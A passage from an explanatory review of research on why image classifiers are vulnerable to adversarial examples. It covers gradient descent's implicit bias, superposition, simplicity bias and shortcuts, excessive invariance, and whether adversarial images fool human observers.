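These failures occur without a shift to new conditions, which is evidence against the view that every adversarial example is a failure outside the training distribution. But a small camera movement can change many pixels by large amounts, so these images may be far outside the usual limits on perturbation size. The failures may have a different cause from the adversarial examples that PGD finds.

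### The kind of network that gradient descent finds

*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) proves that several kinds of convolutional network with random weights can have adversarial examples. These networks are untrained and cannot have learned a shortcut, so they are another counterexample to premise 5. But Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) note in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that results about random weights do not explain the vulnerability of trained networks.

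They studied what training itself contributes. Many different networks can fit the same data, and gradient descent tends to find some kinds rather than others, a tendency known as its implicit bias. Their data come in clusters that are far apart, so a robust classifier is possible. A simplified version, which ignores the spread within each cluster, shows how training can still produce a fragile one:

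1. **The data.** There are 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, 50 labelled positive and 50 negative. Their centres are at right angles to one another, and each is 100 units from the origin. An input's match with a cluster is 1 if it lies at that cluster's centre and 0 if it lies at any other centre.
2. **A robust network.** Each cluster has its own neuron, which stays silent unless the match exceeds 0.5. To turn a positive input into a negative one, an attacker must lower its match with its own cluster from 1 to 0.5 and raise its match with a negative cluster from 0 to 0.5. Each change has a length of 50, so the perturbation has a length of about 71.
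3. **A fragile network.** One neuron adds up the matches with all 50 positive clusters, and another does the same for the negative ones. A positive input gives sums of 1 and 0, so this network is also always correct on clean data.
4. **The attack.** The attacker lowers the match with every positive cluster by 0.01 and raises the match with every negative cluster by 0.01. Both sums are now 0.5, and the slightest further change flips the answer. Each of the 100 changes has a length of 1, and because they are at right angles, their combined length is only √100 = 10.

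For k clusters in d dimensions, the robust network withstands perturbations on the order of √d, while the fragile one fails at about √(d/k). Frei and colleagues prove that if the number of clusters is large but not too large for the dimension, a two-layer network becomes fragile in this way once it has been trained to fit the data. Adding neurons does not help. Their proof covers gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

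This happens because gradient descent adds training inputs to a neuron's weights, so a neuron that favours the positive label accumulates all the positive clusters. Ordinary training does not penalise this because no training input slightly matches many clusters, but an attacker can easily create an input that does.

The same perturbation, with its sign reversed for negative inputs, works on almost every input and on every network that training might produce in this setting. Transfer therefore follows from the shared data and training method.

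This result supports part of the shortcut account. The sum of the matches predicts the label, but a small perturbation can reverse it, so it is a non-robust feature. The network learned this feature even though a robust and equally accurate rule was available. In the task by Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, accuracy and robustness conflict. But the network used only the real positions of the clusters, and the data contained no unintended cue, so the network did not learn a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense. Gradient descent can therefore produce the reliance on fragile features that premise 2 requires, even without such a shortcut.

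Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, proved a more detailed version for ordinary gradient descent over a limited number of steps. Each hidden neuron's weights end up close to an almost equal average of the cluster centres for its label. They also proved that if the training labels identify the individual cluster, the network learns the clusters separately, and combining its outputs gives a robust classifier for the original two labels. Both proofs assume very small starting weights and a number of dimensions, d, that grows at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters.

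The researchers tested the idea on CIFAR-10 by merging its ten categories into two groups of five. They trained one ResNet-18 to predict the group and another to predict the original category, then attacked both on the two-group task. The network trained on ten categories was more robust, and the same was true for telling odd from even handwritten digits. Finer labels do not remove the vulnerability, since standard CIFAR-10 networks already learn from all ten categories but are still vulnerable. Those categories may contain many clusters that the labels do not separate.

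### Superposition

The final explanation concerns how networks represent features. In this research, a feature is a property, such as the presence of a wheel, that a layer represents as a direction in the space of its values. A layer with n dimensions can have at most n directions at right angles to one another. Networks can represent more features than that by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. Overlapping features interfere, because activating one also changes the values the network computes for the others. This interference does little harm when few features are active at once.

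Suppose a layer has two dimensions but represents three features: cat, dog and wheel. It represents cat as (1, 0), dog as (0, 1) and wheel as (−0.6, 0.8). An input's representation is the sum of these directions, weighted by how strongly each feature is present. The network scores each category by how well the representation lines up with that category's direction, then chooses the category with the highest score. It correctly classifies an input that contains only one of the features.

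An attacker starts with a pure cat and changes the features to 0.74 cat, 0.26 dog and 0.36 wheel. The representation becomes

0.74 × (1, 0) + 0.26 × (0, 1) + 0.36 × (−0.6, 0.8) ≈ (0.52, 0.55)

The network now outputs "dog", although the input contains almost three times as much cat as dog. Adding the wheel feature caused much of this change because its direction overlaps with dog and opposes cat. The perturbation has a length of about 0.51. With three dimensions and no overlap, the attacker would have had to make the dog feature as strong as the cat feature, which takes a perturbation of about 0.71.

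Now suppose another network represents wheel in the opposite direction, (0.6, −0.8). The table shows what happens when it receives the same perturbed input.

| Input | Cat score | Dog score | Wheel score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, original network | 1.00 | 0.00 | −0.60 | Cat |
| Perturbed, original network | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.12 | Dog |
| Perturbed, other network | 0.96 | −0.03 | 0.60 | Cat |

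The attack transfers only if the two networks arrange their features in similar ways. This can happen even if wheels don't predict dogs in the data, so transfer is weaker evidence for a shared predictive pattern than it seems.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis tested whether superposition causes vulnerability. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Networks use more superposition when features are rarely active, so the researchers varied how often the features were active across 30 networks. They attacked each network with a perturbation 10% as long as the average input. Vulnerability generally rose with superposition, except for a dip when features were arranged in opposite pairs.

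They also tested the reverse direction and found that adversarial training reduced superposition. Features overlapped about twice as much in the standard networks as in the robust ones.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making the network discard non-robust features, which leaves it fewer features to represent. Elimadi used the same kind of network but made 30 features strong and 70 weak, with a 30-fold difference in scale. At all four levels of feature activity he tested, adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features. At two of those levels, standard training dropped none. On this account, the fall in superposition may be a side effect of training for robustness rather than the reason the network becomes robust.

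However, the design makes this outcome likely. When each feature is active a tenth of the time, the perturbation budget is almost five times the largest value a weak feature can take, so an attacker can easily overwhelm that feature. The networks also only reconstruct their inputs, so these weak features don't predict a label.

Stevinson and colleagues used a classification task in which each input contains separate evidence for several categories, and the correct answer is the category with the most evidence. They could therefore check whether a perturbation had changed the correct answer or only the network's answer. When the network had as many dimensions as categories, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and PGD's perturbations closely matched those calculated from the overlaps, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means identical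 directions). However, the network was linear, and PGD should find the best direction in any linear network, so this match is weaker evidence than the absence of adversarial examples without superposition.

The researchers then varied which kinds of evidence tended to appear together. When each kind appeared independently, networks with different random seeds arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the categories in a ring, the networks arranged their features almost identically, and 98% transferred. The data still caused the transfer, but through correlations between features rather than a fragile cue for the label.

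Superposition can be consistent with the experiments on relabelled images. In the cat example, the attack also added some real evidence for "dog", and a new network trained on many such images could learn from that evidence. An attack can both change predictive patterns and exploit interference.

The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet with different amounts of adversarial training. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity with a small number of active features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, which the researchers take as a sign of less superposition. PGD attacks also raised the average number of active features in a late layer from 126 to 351. Both findings fit the theory, but robust networks might be easier to reconstruct because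 they represent fewer features, as Elimadi's results suggest.

Stevinson and colleagues controlled superposition more directly by adding a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers. They tested whether overlaps between categories in that layer predicted how an attack would affect categories other than the original and the target. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 categories, the correlation was 0.89, but accuracy on clean images was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16.

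In networks without the narrow layer, the correlation was 0.14 under the weakest tested penalty on large weights and 0.79 under the strongest, which pushed the representations into fewer dimensions. Overlap in the final layer therefore seems to explain little about attacks on networks with enough room for their categories. Overlap could still matter in earlier layers, where the features are unknown and harder to measure.

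Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. Gorton and Lewis consider it a possible primary cause, but they could not measure how much of the vulnerability it accounts for because they had no way to change superposition in their ImageNet networks.

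## What happens when shortcuts are added or removed

If reliance on shortcuts causes adversarial vulnerability, giving a network a shortcut should make it easier to attack, and taking one away should make it harder. Experiments that add or remove shortcuts are stronger evidence than comparisons between existing networks, which usually differ in many ways.

All four combinations of shortcut and vulnerability occur:

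| | Easy to attack | Hard to attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Relies on a shortcut** | A standard network that classifies a combined picture of a digit and a vehicle by the digit alone | An adversarially trained network that does the same |
| **Relies on no shortcut** | A network that has memorised wrong labels for black and white squares | A network trained on the same squares with correct labels |

The squares come from Nakkiran's experiment, and the digits and vehicles come from the work on simplicity bias discussed below. A shortcut is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for vulnerability, but adding or removing one could still change how vulnerable a network is.

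### Networks that use only the simplest cue

When several cues predict the label, networks tend to learn the simplest one and neglect the rest, a tendency called simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) studied it with artificial data in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a cue's simplicity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that cue alone.

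In one dataset, each input has 50 numbers. The first is positive in one class and negative in the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. Each of the other 49 falls into one of five bands that alternate between the classes, so separating the classes with one of these numbers takes four thresholds. Any one of the 50 numbers is enough to predict the label perfectly.

A network that used all the numbers would be much harder to attack. Suppose an attacker has to change a number by m to reverse what it indicates. If the network takes a majority vote, the attacker must reverse at least 25 numbers, which takes an ℓ2 perturbation of √25 × m = 5m, compared with m for a network that uses only one number.

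The trained networks used only the simple number. When the researchers shuffled its values among the inputs, which breaks its link to the label, the networks did no better than guessing. Shuffling all the other numbers made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. The networks could learn the complex cues, since they reached 100% accuracy once the researchers removed the simple one. When an attack applied the same perturbation to every input, 99.6% of that perturbation was on the simple number. Networks with three different designs were vulnerable to nearly the same perturbation, which is another reason adversarial examples transfer between networks.

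Networks kept their preference for the simple cue even when it made them less accurate. In another version of the data, the simple cue was right 95% of the time and every complex cue was always right. Six networks still used only the simple cue, so they scored between 94% and 95% on test data.

Shah and colleagues also made images by placing a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph. A 0 always appeared with a car and a 1 with a truck, so the digit is a shortcut if the task is to recognise vehicles. Four standard image classifiers used the digit and ignored the photograph, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

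The researchers attacked three of these designs with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Networks with standard training fell to 0.1% accuracy or less, while adversarially trained networks stayed between 98.1% and 99.1%. The adversarially trained networks still ignored the photographs, so they were robust even though they used the shortcut. They must have learned to read the digit in a way that small changes could not disrupt.

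Simplicity bias can still limit how robust a network becomes. The combined images are a poor test of this because their perturbation budget of 0.3, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, is more than nine times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and the photographs could hardly have helped against it. A better test is a further artificial dataset with ten simple cues and ten complex ones, which were individually harder to reverse. A classifier that used all 20 cues could withstand ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.62, compared with 0.30 for one that used only the simple cues. Adversarial training produced robust networks for budgets up to 0.25, but none of them used the complex cues. At budgets of 0.30 and above, training failed and the networks performed at chance.

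These experiments establish cause and effect in data designed for the purpose. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) reports a related pattern in networks trained on real photographs. The networks' predictions depended on only a few of the directions in which the inputs varied. The researchers then trained successive networks on features that earlier ones had not used, and combined them. The combination withstood Gaussian noise significantly better, but this test did not involve adversarial attacks.

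### Planting a cue in photographs

The effect of an added cue depends on its strength relative to the perturbation budget. Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a slight tint, red for most images in five categories and green for most in the other five. They varied how reliably the tint matched the category group, keeping it equally reliable in the test images. The network was more accurate under attack when the tint was more reliable, and this gain was up to four times as large as the gain on clean images.

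This intervention had the opposite result from the one the shortcut account predicts. The tint gives the network extra evidence that the attacker also has to overcome. But the tint would mislead the network on images where the link between tint and category was reversed, which the attack did not test.

A shortcut can be as small as one pixel. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *One-Pixel Shortcut*, chose a position and a colour for each CIFAR-10 category and set the pixel at that position to that colour in all of the category's training images. They searched 8,192 combinations for the one that changed the category's images by a large and consistent amount. For comparison, they used an existing method that creates an easily learned cue by adding faint noise to the whole image, with a budget of 8/255. The table shows how well ResNet-18 networks classified ordinary test images, which contained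 neither cue.

| Training images | Standard training | Adversarial training, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 94.01% | 82.72% |
| Faint noise added | 19.58% | 83.02% |
| One pixel changed | 15.56% | 11.08% |

Adversarial training stopped the network from relying on the faint noise but not on the pixel, probably because perturbations limited to 8/255 can mask noise of the same size but can barely change a pixel set to an extreme colour. By contrast, covering random patches of each training image raised accuracy with the one-pixel cue from 15.56% to 61.68%, because the patches sometimes hid the pixel.

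Wu and colleagues moved the altered pixels onto randomly chosen pictures to check what the standard network had learned. The network's answer matched the pixel's category 72.43% of the time. These results show that a shortcut can survive adversarial training, but not that it makes a network vulnerable, because the researchers did not measure accuracy under attack.

An added cue can destroy robustness when adversarial training uses a weak attack. To save computation, some researchers replace PGD with a single large step along the sign of the gradient. Training then sometimes undergoes catastrophic overfitting, in which a network becomes steadily more robust and then loses all of its robustness within a few updates. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, triggered this collapse by adding a pattern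 to each CIFAR-10 image:

x̃ = x + β · v(y)

Here v(y) is a coarse pattern of +1s and −1s that is the same for every image with label y, and β is its strength. With training budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, the network stayed robust on the original images but not always on the modified ones:

- When β was much smaller than ε, the network ignored the pattern and was about as robust as before.
- When β was much larger than ε, robustness was high, because an attacker could not reverse the pattern.
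- When β was close to ε, robust accuracy fell to zero.

In the third case, the pattern is useful but not robust enough on its own, because the photograph already contains some of the same coarse variation. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues traced the collapse through the following steps:

1. The network combines the pattern with features of the photograph, since neither is enough under attack.
2. Combining them makes the loss curve more sharply around each image.
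3. A single step along the gradient assumes that the loss is nearly straight, so the attack used in training stops finding effective perturbations.
4. Nothing now penalises fragile features, and the network goes back to using the pattern alone.

With β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255, the collapse came around the eighth pass through the data. The final curvature was about 100 times that of a network trained with PGD, which remained robust on the same images. The researchers then removed the variation in each photograph that overlapped with the patterns, so the network no longer needed to combine the two. After this change, none of the settings they had already tried caused a collapse.

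This is good evidence that a fragile cue can cause vulnerability, since the researchers changed the cue and observed the result. But the cue had this effect only because the single-step attack could fail without stopping the training.

### Removing fine patterns and texture

Removing natural cues is harder than adding artificial ones, because nobody knows all the cues a network uses. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues filtered out fine, high-frequency detail from CIFAR-10 and repeated the single-step training. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 47.0%, close to the 50.6% PGD training achieved on the original images. Clean accuracy fell from 85.6% to 81.1%. At 16/255, however, accuracy under attack still collapsed to 0% with the filtered images.

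The filter alters the cues directly, and its success at 8/255 suggests that fine patterns contribute to the collapse. This result does not show that removing those patterns would protect a standard network, because every network compared had some form of adversarial training.

Texture is another possible shortcut. In 2018, Geirhos, Rubisch and others argued that ImageNet networks recognise objects more by texture than by shape, whereas people do the opposite. They made Stylized-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet in which each photograph takes on the style of a randomly chosen painting. Shape still predicts the label in these images, but texture does not. Networks trained on them relied more on shape and were more accurate on images with distortions such as noise. Those distortions were not chosen to fool the networks, so the result does not show that relying on shape protects a network from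 small adversarial perturbations.

Later work also weakens the link. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) compared 48 networks and found that shape bias was not enough to predict how well they generalised, though this comparison is only correlational. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) disputes the original finding of a texture bias. The earlier test used images whose shape and texture belonged to different categories, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. The newer study instead suppressed shape, texture and colour separately, and found that convolutional networks relied mostly on local shape. If that is right, training against texture does not remove the cue these networks rely on most.

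### Background reliance after adversarial training

Researchers can also make a network less vulnerable and test whether it then relies less on shortcuts. On ImageNet-9, as described earlier, Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarial training often increased reliance on backgrounds. They also trained a new final layer for each of the same 20 adversarially trained networks so it could tell landbirds from waterbirds. In 95% of the training images, the background matched the type of bird. All ten networks with ℓ2 adversarial training, and six of the ten with ℓ∞ training, lost more accuracy than standard networks when the background did not match.

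A linear model shows why this can happen. Suppose a model predicts a number from several features, with weights θ. If the data are Gaussian, its average squared error under attack is

(1 − 2/π) σ² + ( √(2/π) · σ + ε‖θ‖∗ )²

where σ is the standard deviation of its error on clean inputs. As before, ‖θ‖∗ is the ordinary length of the weights for an ℓ2 attack and the sum of their absolute values for an ℓ∞ attack. Adversarial training can reduce this loss by making ‖θ‖∗ smaller, even if σ increases a little.

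In the extreme case where a real feature and a spurious one always have the same value, a model makes the same predictions on clean data whether it gives the real feature a weight of 1 or gives each feature a weight of 0.5. Using both features forces an ℓ2 attacker to spread its perturbation budget across them. The length of the weights falls from 1 to about 0.71, so the attacker has 29% less effect.

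An ℓ∞ attacker can change both features by the maximum amount at once, and the absolute weights add up to 1 in both models, so splitting the weight does not reduce the attack's effect. But if the spurious feature varied over three times the range, a weight of one third on it would give the same predictions. An ℓ∞ attacker would then have a third of the effect, and adversarial training would favour the spurious feature. This fits the weaker and less consistent increase in background reliance after ℓ∞ training.

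Moayeri and colleagues also tested the networks on two benchmarks that change images in different ways. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur and similar corruptions to both objects and backgrounds, and adversarially trained networks kept about the same share of their ImageNet accuracy on it as standard networks did. They kept a smaller share than standard networks did on ObjectNet, which shows household objects against unusual backgrounds. The researchers attribute this difference to the backgrounds, but ObjectNet also changes the objects' rotation and the camera's viewpoint, so this comparison is less conclusive than the ones that change only the background.

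The networks in each comparison had the same architecture but were trained differently on ImageNet, so the increase in background reliance is an effect of adversarial training. Reducing vulnerability therefore need not reduce reliance on every kind of shortcut. Adversarial training could still remove faint shortcuts while strengthening ones that a small perturbation cannot reverse, as it did in the experiment with noise and single pixels.

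### When the object changes but the answer does not

A network that relies on a shortcut can also fail in the opposite way, by keeping its answer when the object itself has changed, which is called excessive invariance. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues demonstrated this in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), using a network that can run backwards, from the final layer to the image. The final layer contains the class scores and many other values that the classifier does not use. They combined the scores from one image with the unused values from another, then ran the network backwards.

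The resulting image looked like the second one, but the network gave it exactly the same 1,000 scores as the first. Almost any picture could therefore receive almost any answer. The network was about as accurate on ImageNet as a ResNet-18. A gradient-based search produced similar failures in a ResNet-152, an ordinary network that cannot be run backwards.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual training loss, which rewards a network for finding enough information to predict the label but not for using all the relevant information. To test this, they trained networks on handwritten digits with an added pixel whose position revealed the category, then tested them on images without the pixel. An ordinary ResNet made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.80% of the test images. When they instead used background textures as the cue and paired them with digits at random in the test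 images, the error rate was 87.83%.

The researchers then changed the loss to penalise the network for leaving information about the category in the unused values. For the reversible network, the error rate fell from 57.09% to 34.73% with the pixel cue, and from 73.71% to 59.99% with the texture. Because the experiments changed both the shortcut and the training objective, they show that a shortcut can cause excessive invariance and that a different objective can reduce it. The researchers did not test whether the new objective also helps against small perturbations.

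Standard robustness tests cannot detect this failure because they are based on the assumption that no perturbation within the budget changes the correct label. A network counts as robust if its answer stays the same, so one that ignores the object can pass easily.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) showed that this assumption can fail for handwritten digits. They altered digits within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, so that a 3 might become a 5, and asked 40 people to label the results. People's labels changed for 37% of the images altered by an automated method and 88% of those that one of the researchers edited by hand.

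One network in the study was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of the test images under any perturbation within the 0.4 budget. But its answers matched people's labels on only 63% of the automatically altered images and 12% of those edited by hand. Although the guarantee was valid, it also covered changes that turned one digit into another.

Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks for robustness with ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.4 and found that larger budgets led to less agreement with people on the altered digits. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less than an undefended network did. This is an intervention, because the researchers varied the training budget directly. Adding small rotations and shifts during training improved agreement, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than the undefended network.

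Their explanation is that the data contain overly robust features, which are harder to change than the object itself. Suppose a feature x₁ is always +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the true category. A second feature, x₂, is +1 or −1, and its sign matches the category 99% of the time in a carefully prepared dataset but about half the time elsewhere. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.99 (an ℓ∞ budget of 0.99) can reverse the sign of x₁ but not of x₂. A network that uses only x₂ is therefore 99% accurate under attack on that dataset by the standard measure, although it ignores the feature that defines the category.

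In this example, x₂ is a shortcut in Geirhos and colleagues' sense, and it makes the network look robust. Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the number of bright pixels plays a similar role in the digit 8. The effect is clearest for digits, where researchers can train networks to withstand large perturbations. The perturbations considered for photographs are commonly smaller, so fewer of them can change what the object is.

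Borji (2026) studied much larger changes in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*. The attack keeps the network's answer correct while requiring the perturbation to exceed a minimum size. On CIFAR-10, the largest minimum was an ℓ2 length of 16, 32 times the usual budget of 0.5. The network still gave every image its original label with almost complete confidence. In a pilot with five people, recognition fell from 85% on clean images to 8% at that size, and participants chose "cannot tell" 83% of the time. The results at that size come from only 12 judgements, but recognition had already fallen to 9% at a length of 12.

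Adversarial training did not help. One network classified 45% of images correctly under an ordinary PGD attack, but the new attack succeeded every time. Across the defences tested, resistance to small perturbations was almost uncorrelated with resistance to the large ones (r ≈ −0.02). Borji also tested a vision transformer, a type of network that tends to rely more on shape, on what remained of the objects. It did worse than a second convolutional network, so relying more on shape did not enable it to recognise them as well as people do.

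Unlike the altered digits, these images turn into noise, not into another object. The attack also adds evidence for the original label, so the network may not have relied on that evidence in ordinary photographs. Much of that evidence seems specific to the attacked network, since a second network kept the original label for only about 36% of the CIFAR-10 images and 10% of the ImageNet ones, compared with about 97% of the altered digits. For photographs, the failure may therefore come more from flaws in the attacked network than from shortcuts in the data.

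## What counts as transfer to a human observer

Several arguments about adversarial examples depend on how people respond to them. For instance, Zhang and colleagues justified a central assumption of their causal account by saying that people are immune to adversarial attacks. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a successful attack on a person.

### Five meanings of "fooling a person"

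Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of a dog so that networks label it "cat". A person who looks at the result might do any of the following:

1. **Notice the perturbation.** The person sees that something is wrong with the picture, such as a faint grain, but still sees a dog.
2. **Guess what a machine would say.** Told that a computer misread the picture, the person picks "cat" from a list of possible answers.
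3. **Lean slightly towards the target class.** Asked which of two altered copies looks more like a cat, the person picks the one perturbed towards "cat" a little more than half the time.
4. **Report a different class.** Asked what the picture shows, the person answers "cat".
5. **See an image whose class has really changed.** The picture now shows a cat, so the person who answers "cat" is right and a network that still answers "dog" is wrong. Tramèr and colleagues produced such images from handwritten digits.

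Noticing a perturbation is different from being misled by it. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) points out that adversarial examples do not have to be imperceptible by definition. If they did, none could exist for humans, because changing a person's answer means changing what that person perceives.

A small effect can look large if researchers report how many participants scored above chance instead of how often participants chose the target class. Suppose every participant has a 52% chance of picking the target class on each of 1,000 questions, where guessing would give 50%. About 90% of the participants will then score above chance, although the perturbation changes only about one answer in 50.

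Researchers need an independent standard for what an image shows to tell whether an observer made a mistake or the image's class really changed. Elsayed and colleagues used the judgement of people with unlimited time. If those people still see a dog, someone who glimpses the picture and answers "cat" has made a mistake. This standard cannot identify mistakes made by people with unlimited time, and Elsayed and colleagues say that studying those mistakes would require a better source of correct answers.

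### A person as an unseen model

PGD calculates its gradient from the network's weights, and nobody can read the corresponding quantities from a brain.

Estimating the gradient from a person's answers is not practical either. Suppose a participant answers "cat" half the time and a small change to the image would raise that to 51%. Measuring the difference with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 20,000 trials with each version of the image. Those trials would measure the effect of only one change, and a typical ImageNet input has 150,528 values that could be changed. Attacks that don't use gradients, such as Square Attack, also need many queries.

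Researchers therefore design the perturbation to fool neural networks and then show the perturbed images to people, just as an attacker uses a surrogate model to attack a commercial one. To try to make the surrogate more like human vision, Elsayed and colleagues attacked ten networks at once and put a layer in front of them that blurs the image as the eye does, more strongly away from the centre of gaze.

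If a perturbation has no effect on people, they may be robust, or the surrogate networks used to create it may be too unlike the brain for the attack to transfer. Elsayed and colleagues leave open the possibility that people with unlimited time are highly vulnerable to attacks that nobody knows how to construct. A positive result is more informative. If the experiment rules out simpler explanations, it shows that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same patterns.

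### Controls

Elsayed and colleagues tested the simplest alternative explanation, that any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, by turning the perturbation upside down before adding it to the photograph. The flipped copy has the same size and nearly the same statistics, but it no longer lines up with the image. On two networks that the researchers had not attacked, the flipped perturbations changed the answer for fewer than 1.5% of images, whereas the unflipped ones succeeded 57% to 89% of the time. If people also make more errors with the unflipped version than with the flipped one, the amount of noise alone cannot be the reason.

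Borji proposes comparing adversarial images with random noise of the same ℓ2 length. This is a looser control than a flipped copy of the perturbation because it matches only the perturbation's size, not its texture. His protocol also prevents participants from seeing the same photograph at two perturbation levels, so they cannot use a clearer version to recognise a badly degraded one.

A flipped copy of the perturbation is an imperfect control because the unflipped one may cover the parts of the dog that distinguish it from a cat, while the flipped one falls elsewhere. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) raise this objection to their own brief-viewing experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They also note that when the only options are "dog" and "cat", answering "cat" may mean only that the picture looks less like a dog.

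Using a target class unrelated to the original image avoids both problems. Elsayed and colleagues perturbed pictures of other things, such as an aeroplane, towards either "dog" or "cat", then made participants choose between those two answers. Both are wrong, and hiding parts of an aeroplane gives participants no obvious reason to prefer either. They perturbed equal numbers of images towards each class, so a participant who tended to answer "dog" would still match the target only half the time.

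Veerabadran and colleagues used a similar design without a time limit. They showed participants two copies of one photograph, each perturbed towards a different incorrect class. In some blocks of trials, participants chose the copy that looked more like the first class, and in others, the second. Someone who always chose the cleaner copy would be right for one class and wrong for the other, and so would average 50%.

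The chance level is 50% with two options, 25% with four and about 2% with 48. Results also depend on which wrong options are offered. An orange blob may seem more like a bagel than a pinwheel only because bagels are that colour, but colour gives no reason to choose "bagel" over "pretzel".

If participants disagree about what an image shows, no model can predict all their answers, and a low score is weak evidence about the model. Reznik and colleagues measured how much people agree about images designed to make networks disagree. The majority answer of other participants predicted an individual's choice about 85% to 87% of the time, while adversarially trained networks predicted it only about half the time, no better than guessing. The images were therefore clear enough to people that the networks' low scores reflect a real difference between networks and people.

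### Do people agree with machines about strange images?

A dispute between two groups of psychologists shows how much the conclusion depends on the measure. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. In one experiment, they instead simply asked, "What is this?"

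Five of the eight experiments used fooling images, patterns that look like abstract designs or television static but that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. These are not adversarial examples in the sense of slightly changed photographs. The other three experiments used handwritten digits with altered pixels, photographs with a small noisy patch in one corner, and computer-rendered objects with a modified surface texture.

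Zhou and Firestone reported the share of participants whose answers matched the machine's more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers used the same data to calculate the average share of answers that matched (*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, 2020).

| Images and task | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
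| Patterns, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static, choose one of eight images for a label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine options | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

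With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses at random will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated how people guessing at random would do under this rule. The probability of no match is (47/48)⁴⁸, or about 36%, and that of exactly one is about 37%. That leaves about 26% with two or more, and adding half of the 37% gives 45%. The reported 88% and 90% are well above this, so the agreement is real, but all 335 participants in the two experiments matched the machine on fewer than half of the images.

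The agreement was also uneven. It was at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images, and much of the remaining agreement came from a few pictures that resembled their labels, including one that clearly showed a chain-link fence. In the experiment where participants guessed the machine's answer, the machine's label was the most popular choice for only a quarter of the images. Zhou and Firestone emphasise the more favourable finding, from the same experiment, that the label was among the five most popular choices for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

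Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own experiments to test what the remaining agreement depended on. They showed participants ten of the patterns, each with four labels to choose from. When the three alternatives to the network's label were random, participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives were picked to share a visible feature with the image, agreement fell to 28.5%, against a chance level of 25%. For example, the network labelled a pattern containing a bright orange curve "volcano", and the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can contain such a curve. The network was more than 99% confident in its answer when choosing from all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

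People usually find that the machine's label fits the picture better than a random one, but when they are offered competing labels, they mostly do not consider the machine's label the best description. The second test is deliberately hard, because the researchers selected competing labels that they thought would also fit. Zhou and Firestone had tried to make their own test harder by using the machine's second choice as the alternative. Dujmović and colleagues reply that when a network has over 99% confidence in its first choice, people may not find its second choice a serious alternative.

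Agreement also depended on which images were shown. For the same ten categories, Dujmović and colleagues compared the patterns that people had rated most and least like the label. The network was equally confident about both sets, but participants agreed with it well above chance on the first and below chance on the second. The researchers also made new static-like images by following a network's gradient from random noise, and participants did no better than chance on any of them.

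Finally, they collected 20 images to which at least nine of ten networks gave the same label with high confidence. When the alternatives were competing labels, people chose the networks' label less often than chance. So images that transfer between networks need not transfer to people. But all ten networks were convolutional and pre-trained on ImageNet, which makes them far more similar to one another than to a person.

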